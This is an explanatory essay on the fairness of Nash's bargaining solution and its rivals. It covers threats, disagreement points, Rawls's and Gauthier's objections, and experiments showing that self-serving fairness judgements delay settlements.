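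The same thing happens in the first problem. Equal gains give Ada 33 dollars and Ben 67. Equal sacrifices give Ada 67, which leaves each of them 33 units short of their best possible result. The 50–50 split is halfway between. Nalebuff found, however, that Nash's solution also depends on whether it is applied to gains or sacrifices in problems like the second one, where one party can get everything he wants and still leave something for the other. When Ben can use only 50 dollars, Nash's axioms give 50–50 if applied to gains, but they give Ada 75 if applied to sacrifices. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the same either way, because two people who get the same fraction of their best possible gain also give up the same fraction.

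Rachmilevitch suggests reading scale invariance as the moral principle that a person's share should not depend on how intensely the other person wants the thing they are dividing. For example, Ada should not get more because Ben cares less. On that view, Nash's solution is right to ignore the difference between one unit of utility per dollar and half a unit. A person who thinks Ben's hunger should affect the split will reject the principle.

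Nash's solution is connected to the two solutions that compare utilities, the egalitarian and the utilitarian. Harsanyi showed in 1959 that for any two-person problem, we can choose units in which these two solutions agree. The outcome they agree on is always Nash's. For example, if we multiply the risk-averse Ben's utilities by about 11.5, a 67–33 split gives him and Ada a gain of 67 units each, and no other split has a higher total. Rachmilevitch uses this fact to show that Nash's is the only continuous, scale-invariant solution for two people that always gives each of them at least the smaller of their utilitarian and egalitarian payoffs. No scale-invariant solution can guarantee this for three or more people.

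### An arbitrator who does not know the units

Comparisons of utility between people may make sense even if we have no way to make them. Mariotti takes this position in *Fair Bargains*, quoting Jon Elster and John Roemer's analogy with the question of whether it was raining when Caesar crossed the Rubicon, which has a correct answer that we may never find. An arbitrator who can't make the comparisons wants a decision that would still look fair if the correct units of utility became known.

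Mariotti's test of fairness, a weak principle named after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen, rules out choosing a pair of payoffs if another available pair dominates it. One pair dominates another if it is better for both people, or would be if they swapped payoffs. For example, (50, 75) dominates (70, 45), because swapping the first pair gives (75, 50). Choosing (70, 45) would be hard to defend to anyone who thinks it should not matter who gets which payoff. The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions both pass this test.

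Suppose the arbitrator gives Ada 70 of the 100 dollars and Ben 30, and later evidence shows that a dollar was worth 1 unit to Ada and 1.5 units to Ben. Their payoffs were therefore (70, 45), while an equal split would have given them (50, 75). If we ignore who receives which payoff, the arbitrator chose a dominated agreement, because 75 exceeds 70 and 50 exceeds 45. For any other unequal split, we can choose units that give the same result.

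In this case, no agreement dominates an equal split, directly or after the parties' gains are swapped, whatever the units. Nash's solution has this property in every case. An agreement that dominated it would have a larger product of gains, since swapping the gains doesn't change their product, but Nash's solution already has the largest product in any units. Mariotti proved that it is the only scale-invariant solution that is never dominated in this way. The proof doesn't use independence of irrelevant alternatives, and a version of it still works when the parties can't use lotteries.

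The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails the test. In Mariotti's example, it gives the parties payoffs of about 0.78 and 0.69, when they could have had 0.725 and 0.80. Swapping the second pair gives 0.80 and 0.725, which is better for both parties than the Kalai–Smorodinsky payoffs.

This is probably the best fairness argument for Nash's solution because it assumes so little about what fairness requires, but it assumes more about the arbitrator's ignorance. The arbitrator has to guard against every possible choice of units, even implausible ones. Mariotti agrees that if the arbitrator knew one person would benefit twice as much from learning the trumpet as another would from learning the drums, the arbitrator should use that information. If the arbitrator knows even roughly that Ben is hungry and Ada is not, it is no longer clear why the decision should guard against units that make Ada the hungrier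 one.

### Dividing goods without much envy

A second argument for the product of gains comes from allocating goods that can't be divided, such as houses or course places. The maximum Nash welfare rule chooses the allocation with the largest product of the recipients' utilities. If getting nothing has a utility of zero for everyone, the rule is Nash's solution without lotteries.

Allocations like these can't always avoid envy, since somebody has to go without when two people want one house. A more modest aim is envy-freeness up to one good: Ada may prefer Ben's bundle to her own, but removing some single item from his bundle would end her envy. Ioannis Caragiannis and several co-authors proved that the Nash rule always achieves this when the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, as Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) recount in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*. If Ada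 would still envy Ben no matter which one item was removed from his bundle, then moving some item from Ben to Ada would raise the product, so the allocation could not have had the largest product.

Earlier work had shown that no other rule of this general type guarantees envy-freeness up to one good. In October 2026, Celine and colleagues proved that the result holds under much weaker requirements. We can fix any number, say 100, and require only that envy disappear after the removal of 100 items, or that each of *n* people would have at least 1/*n* of the total value, by their own reckoning, if they received 100 more items. The Nash rule is still the only one that meets either requirement in every problem. The other rules compared each maximise a continuous function of the utilities that increases whenever anyone's utility does.

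The proof uses identical goods, and a simple case shows why other rules fail. Suppose there are 1,200 identical tokens, each worth 1 unit to Ada and half a unit to Ben. Giving them 600 each maximises the product of their utilities, and neither envies the other. Giving Ada all 1,200 maximises the total. Equalising their utilities gives Ada 400 tokens and Ben 800, so Ada would envy him until he lost 400. These gaps grow in proportion to the number of tokens, so with enough tokens they exceed any fixed allowance.

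Testing for envy has the advantage of not requiring comparisons between people's utilities, since Ben judges both bundles by his own preferences. The test can also be used against the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which the theorem doesn't cover because the solution depends on the best that each person could get. When Ben can use only 50 dollars, that solution gives him 33 and Ada 67, and he would rather have Ada's share.

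The argument is less persuasive to someone who cares about comparing people's utilities. With 600 tokens each, Ada has twice Ben's utility, and if his need is greater, such a person would still object to the split even though neither envies the other. Gul and Pesendorfer add that envy depends on how we describe what people receive. The same utilities can be envy-free under one description of the goods but not another, and a dispute over a joint project may have no separate bundles to compare.

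### Would a rational arbitrator toss a coin?

Peitler (2024) argues in *Rational Bargaining* that no arbitrator with rational preferences could follow Nash's solution. Suppose the arbitrator has one indivisible item to give to Ada or Ben.

1. Nash's solution is to toss a fair coin. It rejects giving the item directly to Ada, and it rejects giving it directly to Ben.
2. An arbitrator who follows it must therefore strictly prefer the toss to both of its possible results.
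3. By the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, a lottery is worth the average of its results. An average can't be higher than both of the numbers that go into it.
4. So an arbitrator who satisfies those axioms can't strictly prefer the toss.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also requires the toss, so it fails for the same reason. Yet both solutions assume that Ada and Ben follow the axioms that the arbitrator would have to break.

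Peitler turns the argument into a condition called no benefit of randomisation: an agreement that is among the best when lotteries are not allowed must still be among the best when they are. The relative utilitarian solution is the only one that satisfies this condition along with efficiency, scale invariance, weak forms of symmetry and independence, and a requirement that any lottery between two chosen agreements also be acceptable. It selects the agreement with the largest total gain, where each person's gain is a fraction of the most that person could gain.

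Pivato had defended the same solution differently, arguing that people who expected to face a long series of random bargaining problems, with an equal chance of being on either side of each, would prefer it to any other scale-invariant solution. Bruner's argument for the utilitarian rule relied on a similar assumption about changing sides.

People often reply to Peitler that the coin toss is fair because it gives both people a chance, and that rational preferences should make room for fairness. Peitler suggests three other reasons why the toss appeals to us. People may enjoy being treated even-handedly in public, a toss is the obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. To set these reasons aside, Peitler considers an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret, and doubts that this is still strictly better than giving the item to one of them.

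Someone can reasonably think that a secret coin toss matters, because Ada had a real chance of getting the item if the arbitrator tossed a coin and no chance if the arbitrator always meant to give it to Ben, even if she never finds out which happened. But the toss matters less than it may seem, because the arbitrator's indifference between two equally good claims would leave open how to choose between them.

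Accepting the argument seriously weakens the case for the symmetric split. When Ada and Ben divide 100 dollars and both have utility proportional to money, their fractions always add up to 1. The relative utilitarian solution therefore allows every efficient division, including 100–0, as Peitler acknowledges. If both have square-root utility, it selects 50–50, but only because each extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has more.

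An arbitrator can prefer an equal division of the money to a coin toss for all of it without breaking any axiom of rational choice, since the equal division is not a lottery. But when Ada's and Ben's utility is proportional to money, Nash's framework treats the equal division and the toss as the same agreement. An arbitrator who prefers the equal division must therefore care about something besides utility, such as how much money each of them ends up with. Chen and Maskin study solutions that can depend on more than utility, and give the example of a fifty-fifty split of a single good.

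## Is the symmetric split fair when the parties start from unequal positions?

Nash's solution divides the gains from an agreement, measured from the disagreement point, regardless of how the parties reached that point. Ned, who could make 50 dollars without Homer, ended up with 100 of the 150 dollars they could create together. Suppose he makes his 50 dollars by farming a field that he seized from Homer. His share is still 100. If Homer still had the field and could make the same 50 dollars from it, Homer would get 100 and Ned 50. The two men split a surplus of 100 dollars evenly in both cases, so the even split lets Ned keep the 50 dollars he gained from the theft.

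The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions also measure gains from the disagreement point, so switching to one of them doesn't answer the objection.

### How a threat changes the split

A party can sometimes deliberately make disagreement worse for the other side. In 1953, Nash extended his theory to such cases with a three-step game.

1. Each party chooses a threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail, and commits itself to carrying it out.
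2. Each party learns the other's threat and then names a demand.
3. If the demands fit within what is available, both get what they asked for. Otherwise both carry out their threats.

The threats set the disagreement point, and the parties then play the smoothed demand game, so both can expect Nash's solution from that point. When they are dividing a sum of money *M*, Ada's share is (*M* + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2. She therefore wants the difference between their disagreement payoffs, *d*₁ − *d*₂, to be as large as possible, and Ben wants it as small as possible.

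With 100 dollars to share and nothing for either if they disagree, Ada and Ben each get 50. Now suppose Ada can commit to an action that would cost her 10 dollars and Ben 50 if they disagree. The surplus rises to 160 dollars, because an agreement now also avoids 60 dollars of losses. Each gains 80 relative to disagreement, so Ada gets 70 and Ben gets 30. The threat earns Ada 20 dollars even though she never carries it out. In general, a threat pays if it would cost the other party more than it would cost the person making it.

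Ben may have a threat too. Suppose he can commit to an action that would cost him 5 dollars and Ada 25. The table shows the final division in each case, with Ada's share first.

| | Ben makes no threat | Ben threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Ada makes no threat | 50–50 | 40–60 |
| Ada threatens | 70–30 | 60–40 |

Ada and Ben each do better by threatening, whatever the other does, so they end up at 60–40. Every dollar one gains by changing threats is a dollar the other loses, which makes the choice of threats a zero-sum game. All equilibria of such a game give the same payoffs, so the theory still leads to a single division. Nash proved a similar result for parties who can't pay each other.

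### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Nash assumed that something compels people to carry out their threats. Without that compulsion, Ada has no reason to spend 10 dollars on hurting Ben once the talks have failed. Ben knows this and can ignore her threat, so they return to 50–50. Binmore (1988) argues in *Social Contract II* that announcing a commitment is not the same as making one, so any theorist who lets threats affect the result has to explain why anyone would believe them.

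Threats are easier to believe when the parties will keep dealing with each other. In *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model*, Houba and Wen (2007) studied alternating offers in which the parties can harm each other after every refusal, as a union does by striking. These models generally have many equilibria, and in some of them the parties agree late or never, even though both know everything relevant. Ada's threat might therefore bring her 70 dollars, but the theory no longer implies that it will.

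Nash's threats also affect only what happens if the parties never reach a deal. Dasgupta and Maskin (2007), in *Bargaining and Destructive Power*, let the parties do damage while they are still talking. A union might stop maintaining the machines, for example, and so remove the agreements that would have been best for management. The parties take turns, and each can destroy a small part of the set of possible agreements before making an offer. If they have equal power to destroy, they settle immediately, close to the agreement where a line drawn from the disagreement point divides the set into two equal areas. Ada and Ben still divide 100 dollars equally. But when Ben can use only 50 dollars, Ada gets 62.50, between the 50 of Nash's solution and the 67 of Kalai and Smorodinsky's. If both can use all the money and Ada can destroy twice as much at each turn, the same reasoning gives her about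 59.

Power can affect how the parties divide the surplus as well as where they start. In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics imagine two siblings with an inheritance of 10 euros. If they fought over it in court, they would waste 7 euros, and the one with the better lawyer would get 2 while the other got 1. Nash's solution splits the 7 euros evenly, for totals of 5.50 and 4.50. But the siblings could first agree to take 2 and 1, and then consider a fight over the remaining 7. If that fight would also give them 2 and 1, they can agree on those amounts too. If they repeat this until nothing is left, they get about 6.67 and 3.33. An equal division of the surplus may therefore favor the weaker party, because it lets the stronger one's advantage affect only the disagreement point.

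### The pianist and the trumpeter

In 1953, as Binmore notes, Howard Raiffa compared Nash's axioms with rival sets as candidates for a fair arbitration scheme. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite soon built on this work to settle a moral problem between two people. Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, asked how two neighbours should share their evenings. Luke plays classical piano, Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and each can hear the other. Braithwaite gave them these utilities, with Luke's first:

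| | Matthew plays | Matthew is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays | 1, 2 | 7, 3 |
| Luke is silent | 4, 10 | 2, 1 |

Luke and Matthew do best by taking turns. If they can't agree, both will play at once, which is the worst result for Luke but only the second worst for Matthew, who would rather have the noise than silence.

To compare the two men's utilities, Braithwaite derived a common unit from the geometry of the problem, with 4 points on Luke's scale equal to 5 on Matthew's. He then chose the division of evenings that gives both men equal gains compared with both playing at once. Luke plays on 17 evenings out of 43 and Matthew on 26. Nash's solution from the same starting point gives Luke only one evening in 14.

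The division depends heavily on what happens without an agreement. If we measure the gains from silence instead, perhaps because the building has a rule against noise, Braithwaite's method gives Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17, even though the men and their tastes haven't changed. Neither starting point is obviously neutral, because choosing between them means deciding whether Matthew has a right to make noise or Luke has a right to quiet.

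Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objected that Matthew gets more evenings only because he minds the noise less. To make the point clearer, he supposed that Matthew played the drums and didn't care whether Luke, now a violinist, was playing too. On Braithwaite's analysis it would then be fair for Matthew to play as often as he liked. "Certainly something has gone wrong," Rawls wrote, since giving to each according to his threat "is hardly the principle of fairness". He did not object to game theory as mathematics, or as an account of how rational egoists might behave.

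Rawls thought it was a mistake to begin with the particular case and take the parties' preferences and positions as given. He proposed that people should first agree on the principles for judging complaints, knowing that the same principles will bind them in future cases they can't foresee. Matthew would then hesitate to propose that the neighbour who minds noise less should get more evenings, because his next neighbour might be a drummer who minds it even less than he does.

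### Bargains struck from weakness

Rawls kept this objection throughout his career. In a late passage quoted in Otsuka's *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025), he rejects "To persons according to their threat advantage" as a basis for political justice. He counts wealth, political power and native endowments as sources of this advantage, along with ordinary threats. He holds that society's basic rules should not reflect any of them, because they depend on history and luck.

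The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that a bargaining solution can predict well what bargainers will do without being a good account of what they ought to get. Workers who would otherwise starve may agree to terrible wages and conditions. The bargain may even split the gains in utility symmetrically between them and their employer, since escaping starvation is a large gain. Sen thought we could still say that the employer exploits them.

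The weaker party can suffer even if the disagreement point looks equal. Luban (1985), in *Bargaining and Compromise*, describes two people, Rich and Poor, who get 1,000 dollars if they agree how to divide it. Rich offers Poor 100 dollars and threatens to walk away, and Poor needs the money too badly to refuse. Luban notes that this split may satisfy both equally, if 100 dollars does as much for Poor as 900 does for Rich, but he attributes it to "sheer economic bullying".

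Nash's solution reproduces much of this without any threat. Suppose Rich and Poor are dividing 1,000 dollars, and neither gets any of it if they disagree. Poor owns 1 dollar and values each doubling of what he owns equally, while Rich's utility is proportional to money. The solution gives Rich about 837 dollars and Poor about 163. The same effect reduced the risk-averse Ben's share, but here it comes from poverty. An arbitrator who thought that Poor's need gave him a stronger claim would instead shift money toward Poor.

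In *Theories of Justice*, the political philosopher Brian Barry distinguishes justice as mutual advantage from justice as impartiality. Justice as mutual advantage starts from what everyone would get without cooperation, then divides what cooperation adds. Splitting the difference is a natural rule for that division. Barry objects that the rule does not determine what the starting point should be, and that a person's power to harm others is no reason for that person to get more. Justice as mutual advantage also offers nothing to people who can neither help nor harm the others, because there is no surplus to share with them.

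The economist John Roemer argued that the problem is more basic than the choice of starting point, because bargaining theory considers only the parties' utilities. In utility terms, the Ned who built up his own farm and the Ned who seized Homer's field face the same bargaining problem, so a rule based only on utilities must treat them alike. Such a rule also can't distinguish a dispute over medicine from one over concert tickets if the payoffs match.

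*Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory* (2016) shows how much Nash's proof relies on the restriction that a bargaining rule can depend only on payoffs. The paper restates his axioms for rules that can also depend on the actual outcomes and people's preferences over them, and the axioms then hardly restrict the choice. Nash's proof replaced the parties' problem with a symmetric square of payoffs, but a rule that also depends on outcomes and preferences can treat the two problems differently.

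The philosopher Thomas Scanlon accepted Roemer's criticism of bargaining theory. In *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (1986), he argued that claims of justice have to name particular goods, such as food, shelter and education, and explain why people with different tastes all have an interest in them. For example, he thought a just society gives everybody a fair chance to practise a religion but doesn't compensate people whose faith makes them feel guilty, as a society that aimed at equal utility would have to. If Scanlon is right, we can't describe a fair disagreement point in utilities alone, because we need to know what the parties have and how they came to have it.

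### Gauthier's correction

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier kept the bargaining but tried to correct its starting point. He wanted to show that people concerned only with their own interests have reason to accept moral constraints. He used a version of John Locke's proviso on acquiring property, which forbids a person to gain by making others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence. Under this proviso, the disagreement point must exclude whatever the parties gained by force or fraud.

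The proviso removes Ada's threat because carrying it out would leave Ben at −50, and he would have had 0 if Ada weren't there. The bargaining therefore starts from 0 and 0 and ends at 50–50. The proviso also requires Ned to give back Homer's field. But if Ned earns his 50 dollars by his own skill on his own land, he keeps the advantage. Rawls would not let society's basic rules reflect native endowments in this way.

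Gauthier used a story about masters and slaves to explain why a selfish person would accept the proviso. The masters propose to give up their whips and chains if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides would gain, because coercion is expensive for the masters and painful for the slaves. But once the masters have disarmed, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving, since they agreed only to escape the threat. Gauthier concluded that rational people will willingly keep only those agreements that don't build on coercion, so anyone who wants reliable partners has a reason to give up the gains from coercion before bargaining.

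This argument works only if the stronger party can't easily rearm. If the masters can bring back the whips whenever the former slaves stop serving, they have a selfish reason to continue, and the masters don't need their willing cooperation.

Gauthier's bargainers aim at mutual advantage and are prepared to make concessions. Uzan-Milofsky argues in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (2006) that this amounts to giving them equal bargaining power, and that Gauthier therefore builds his moral standards into the theory rather than deriving them from self-interest.

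In his 1986 book, Gauthier divided the surplus by minimising the largest relative concession, which for two people gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Uzan-Milofsky recounts that by 1993 he had abandoned several key points of the book, and he came to prefer Nash's solution to his own rule. The change makes no difference for Ada and Ben, since both rules give 50–50 once the proviso removes the threat.

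### Fairness that respects power

Binmore agrees with the critics that Nash's solution "has no merit as an ethical concept", because ethical decisions require comparing people's utilities and Nash's axioms exclude such comparisons. He uses the solution to predict what self-interested people would agree to under ideal conditions. On this view, disliking the predicted outcome is no objection to the solution, just as disliking the answer to a sum doesn't make it wrong.

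Binmore rejects Gauthier's search for principles of rational bargaining that hold in every setting. What bargainers can expect depends on what they are able to do, so the theorist has to describe their options first. The starting point should therefore be people's actual situation, including whatever power they have. Binmore still hopes to reach a conclusion close to Rawls's, but from premises that a sceptical conservative could accept.

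If fairness norms select among equilibria, as Binmore holds, they can help the weaker party only within limits. Suppose that Ada and Ben are dividing 100 dollars, and Ada can be sure of 60 over time whatever Ben does. An agreement that gives her 50 won't last, because nobody outside the game will enforce it. The lasting agreements run from 60–40 to 100–0, and a shared sense of fairness helps the two settle on one of them without fighting. The norm can therefore help Ben avoid a 90–10 split, but it can't get him 50–50.

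Power may also shape the fairness norm over time. To judge whether two people's gains are equal, people need a standard for comparing them. In his later books, Binmore argues that these standards evolve until the agreement people judge fair is the one that Nash's solution predicts. This is possible because, as Harsanyi showed, we can always choose units in which the gains at Nash's solution are equal. If so, people would sincerely call a division fair when it only reflected their relative power.

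In 2010 the philosopher Michael Moehler proposed a compromise, the stabilised Nash bargaining solution. It first meets everyone's basic needs, if there is enough to do so, and then lets people's shares above that level reflect their bargaining power. If Ben needs 40 dollars to live on, he gets at least 40, even though Ada's threat would otherwise leave him with 30. Moehler argues that people who can't meet their needs under an agreement have little to lose by breaking it, so a stronger party who wants lasting cooperation should leave them enough.

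Moehler intends the rule for people who share no richer moral ideals and have only their own interests to reason from, and he doesn't claim that it is all there is to justice. But the guarantee seems weakest where it matters most. If Ben is too isolated or too ill to cause trouble by breaking the agreement, stability gives Ada no reason to provide for him.

### Must the stronger party have a reason to accept it?

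These philosophers disagree less about bargaining than about whether fair terms must be ones the stronger party has reason to accept, whatever that party cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* divides contract theorists in a similar way. Some, like Gauthier, try to derive morality from non-moral reasons. Others, like Rawls, start with people who already accept some moral demands, such as treating one another as free and equal.

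Suppose Ben asks Ada to give up her threat. Rawls can tell her that the threat gives her no claim to the extra 20 dollars, even if she would lose by giving it up. Gauthier has to show her that she'll do better with a partner who cooperates willingly. Moehler can urge her to leave Ben enough to live on, for the sake of peace. Binmore would first ask whether she can carry out the threat. If she can, he has no argument that she must accept 50.

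Theories that appeal to the stronger party's interests have an advantage if some people will never respond to anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan that even a few self-seekers can lead everyone to behave selfishly, so social rules should work for self-seekers too. The opposing argument is that most people aren't like this, and that people who trust one another can manage better arrangements than egoists could and may find rules designed for egoists foolish.

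This is a good reason to want institutions that powerful people will support, but a weaker reason to let their support decide what is fair. Ben can be right that 70–30 is unfair even if he can do nothing about it, just as the slaves could be right that slavery was wrong before anyone had the power to end it. A theory in which a split is unfair only once the weaker party has some leverage would leave out the cases where people most need the word "unfair".

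### When the starting point is fair

The arbitrator's arguments for Nash's solution don't depend on how the parties reached the disagreement point, so they are strongest when nobody has a complaint about it. One argument is that an arbitrator who knows only the payoffs has no reason to favour either side. Another is that Nash's solution is never dominated in any units. Mariotti tests for dominance using utilities net of the disagreement utilities, and takes the disagreement point as given.

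Unequal starting points can be fair. Suppose Ada and Ben earned the same amount, and Ada saved 20 dollars that she can use only if the talks fail. Splitting the difference gives her 60 dollars and Ben 40. Someone who thinks Ada is entitled to benefit from her savings can accept this split and still explain why the 20 dollars she gained through her threat are different.

Another objection is that Poor needs the money more, even if Rich's greater wealth is legitimate. Rawls's view also shows that an equal start doesn't necessarily lead to Nash's solution. He measures mutual benefit from an equal division of income and wealth, and he favours the arrangement that gives the least advantaged the most. Suppose Ada and Ben would have 20 each under equality, and can choose between one arrangement that gives them 40 and 35 and another that gives them 60 and 30. The product of their gains over equality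 is 300 under the first and 400 under the second, so Nash's solution is the second. Rawls would choose the first because Ben, who is worse off under both, gets 35 instead of 30.

Raising what the parties get if bargaining fails also leaves them less to bargain over. In *Justice as Optimific Bargaining*, Studtmann (2025) answers Rawls by treating the disagreement point as a set of rights that people choose on moral grounds. They choose the highest disagreement payoffs they can, which equalises their bargaining power. His own rule for dividing what remains sometimes gives payoffs that the parties can't reach, so he treats it as an ideal that Nash's solution approximates.

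Suppose Ada and Ben each have a right to 40 of the 100 dollars, whether or not they agree. Only 20 dollars are left to bargain over, so even if Ada got all of it, she would have 60 and Ben 40. That is more than Ben got when he had no such right and Ada could threaten him, even though they split the surplus evenly in that case.

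## What happens when the parties disagree about which split is fair?

Suppose Ada and Ben pick different kinds of fruit, and a buyer will pay them 100 dollars for the whole harvest once they agree how to share the money. Ada picked 80 kilos and Ben picked 20, but Ben's fruit accounts for 75 of the 100 dollars because it sells for more per kilo. Ada thinks they should split the money by weight, which gives her 80 dollars. Ben thinks they should split it by value, which gives him 75. A friend suggests 50 each.

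All three principles treat interchangeable people alike. If Ada and Ben had picked equal amounts of the same fruit, each of them would get 50 dollars under any of these principles. The symmetry axiom therefore can't settle their argument, just as it can't distinguish Nash's solution from its rivals.

Suppose Ada and Ben each name a principle, and the buyer pays only if they name the same one. As with the sums of money in the demand game, any of the three principles can be an equilibrium, because whoever switches gets nothing. With a shared custom, they would know which principle to name. Without one, each may hold out for the one they prefer, and then neither gets anything.

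### Self-serving judgements of fairness

People tend to favour the principle that suits them. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe a 1979 study by Messick and Sentis, who told participants that one person had earned 25 dollars for 7 hours' work and asked what another should get for 10 hours. Participants who imagined working the 10 hours themselves said 35.24 dollars on average, while those who imagined the other person working them said 30.29. Pay in proportion to hours would be 35.71 dollars, so on average people wanted almost exactly proportional pay for their own extra hours but only about half the proportional increase for somebody else's.

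A slight change in the scenario can also change which division seems fair. A review of legal experiments on FindLaw, a legal information site, describes a 1985 study by Hoffman and Spitzer in which one member of each pair had the power to choose the outcome alone. When nobody suggested that this person deserved the power, 61 per cent of pairs split the money almost evenly. When the person had won the power in a game and the experimenters said it had been "earned", 32 per cent did. Even when a coin toss had decided who got the power, saying that the winner had earned it lowered the figure to 50 per cent.

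Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested whether self-serving judgements make negotiations fail. Their participants acted out a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist demanded 100,000 dollars from a car driver. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, sets out the procedure:

1. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas, and knew that the other side had the same pages.
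2. Each privately wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement, and guessed what a real judge had awarded after reading the file. A guess within 5,000 dollars of the award earned a 1-dollar bonus.
3. They then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a settlement cost each side 5,000 dollars in legal fees.
4. If they never settled, the driver paid the judge's award, which was 30,560 dollars, and each side owed 25,000 dollars in fees.

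Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money. Going to the judge left the motorcyclist with $5,560 and cost the driver $55,560, so both would have been better off settling at the start for any amount in between.

In an earlier version of the experiment, from 1993, the motorcyclists' idea of a fair settlement was on average 17,709 dollars higher than the drivers'. Pairs with larger gaps settled less often, but this might only be because stubborn people both exaggerate their claims and refuse to compromise. In 1995 the experimenters therefore varied when people learned which side they were on. Pairs who learned it after reading the file and writing down their judgements settled 94 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for pairs who learned it before reading. The two sides' ideas of fairness differed only in the pairs who learned it before reading. Since the experimenters assigned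 the timing at random, stubbornness can't explain the difference.

The true effect is probably smaller. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and found that learning one's role early again reduced settlements, but by much less. When they combined the old and new data in a Bayesian analysis, most of the weight shifted to the hypothesis of no effect. They still considered the replication a success, because the results pointed the same way and people who gave more weight to their own side's legal arguments settled less often.

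It's also unclear whether people have to read the evidence in their role to become biased. Spamann (2024) randomly assigned students to argue one side of a mock Supreme Court case. More than half of those arguing for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those arguing for the respondent. The gap was larger when students learned their side 30 minutes before the argument than when they learned it five days earlier, before reading any of the law. Perhaps having to argue for a side is enough to bias people. However, the students were predicting a court's decision rather than judging what was fair, and the two kinds of bias can behave differently.

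Two sides predict the award more similarly, and settle more often, when each first lists the weaknesses in its own case. In their 1997 follow-up with 49 pairs of business students, Babcock and colleagues asked half the pairs to do this before negotiating. Ninety-six per cent of those pairs settled, compared with 65 per cent of the others, and the two sides' predictions differed by about 4,700 dollars instead of 21,800. Telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier research, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

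Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, gave the same kind of prompt to half of 468 law students. The prompt reduced the bias in their predictions of the ruling, but they remained biased about what settlement was fair. This may be because a judge's award can prove a prediction wrong but can't prove that someone's idea of fairness was mistaken.

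### Can fairness rule out every agreement?

Two people who care only about money can always find a division that both prefer to nothing. Birkeland and Tungodden (2013), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, showed that two people who care about fairness may not be able to. In their main example, a person who receives a fraction *x* of the money and thinks the fair fraction is *s* has utility

*u* = *x* − β(*x* − *s*)²,

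where β is the weight that the person puts on fairness. Utility is zero if there is no agreement. Suppose Ada and Ben both have a weight of 8. Ada thinks 80 dollars is her fair share, so an offer of 50 has a utility of 0.5 − 8 × 0.3² = −0.22 for her, and she would rather have nothing. Ben thinks he should get 75, and 50 dollars is just barely acceptable to him, since 0.5 − 8 × 0.25² = 0.

Setting *u* to zero gives the smallest share that a person will accept:

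(1 + 2β*s* − √(1 + 4β*s*)) / 2β.

If the two people's smallest acceptable shares add up to more than the total, they cannot agree. The table shows the formula's results for the fruit pickers, with weights of 8, for every combination of the three principles in which their claims add up to more than 100 dollars.

| Ada's principle | Ben's principle | Least Ada accepts | Least Ben accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
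| Amount picked (80) | Market value (75) | 54 | 50 | 104 |
| Amount picked (80) | Equal shares (50) | 54 | 30 | 84 |
| Equal shares (50) | Market value (75) | 30 | 50 | 80 |

Incompatible fairness principles do not always prevent a deal. Birkeland and Tungodden proved that the talks must fail if the shares that the two people consider fair for themselves add up to more than the total and both put enough weight on fairness. If those shares add up to exactly the total, some agreement is always possible, however much the two care about fairness.

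How often talks fail depends on how strong people's principles are. Birkeland and Tungodden cite estimates from two earlier experiments that put the average weight at 6.0 and 7.7. In the top row of the table, talks fail once both weights exceed about 6.6, a value between the two estimates. In the bottom row, they fail only once the weights reach about 32. The model also assumes that people don't mind the unfairness of ending up with nothing. If Ada thinks she deserves 80 dollars and resents getting none of it, she has more reason to compromise.

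Strong principles can help a bargainer when a deal is still possible. If Ben cares only about money and Ada puts a weight of 8 on getting 80 dollars, Nash's solution gives her about 72 dollars. She might also benefit from pretending to have such principles.

In an experiment by Birkeland, pairs earned money by typing, at high or low pay rates assigned at random. They pooled their earnings and made alternating offers on how to split them, while the money shrank by 4 per cent a round. All 15 pairs with the same output and pay rate split the money equally. Of the 97 pairs whose output or pay rates differed, 51 per cent chose an unequal split and 22 took more than five rounds to agree, compared with one of the other 15. This is evidence that differing claims delay agreement, but a delay doesn't mean that no acceptable agreement existed.

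### How firmly do people hold their principles?

Pham, Jiang and Kamijo (2025), in *When Norms are Abandoned*, asked 114 students in Japan to choose a rule for dividing money before they knew what position they would be in. A test of effort then decided who would contribute more to a joint investment, and anyone who failed to reach an agreement got their contribution back. If one person put in 400 yen, the other put in 100 and the total grew to 2,000, the three rules gave these results:

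| Rule | Higher contributor | Lower contributor | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25% |
| Equal gain | 1,150 | 850 | 40% |
| Proportional division | 1,600 | 400 | 35% |

Pairs who had chosen different rules had to bargain. Pairs who had chosen the same rule could apply it, but in 48 per cent of these pairs at least one person insisted on bargaining instead. When a pair abandoned equal division, the higher contributor was always the one who wanted to. When a pair abandoned proportional division, it was the lower contributor in 42 of 43 cases. Many people therefore gave up a principle they had sincerely chosen when it cost them money.

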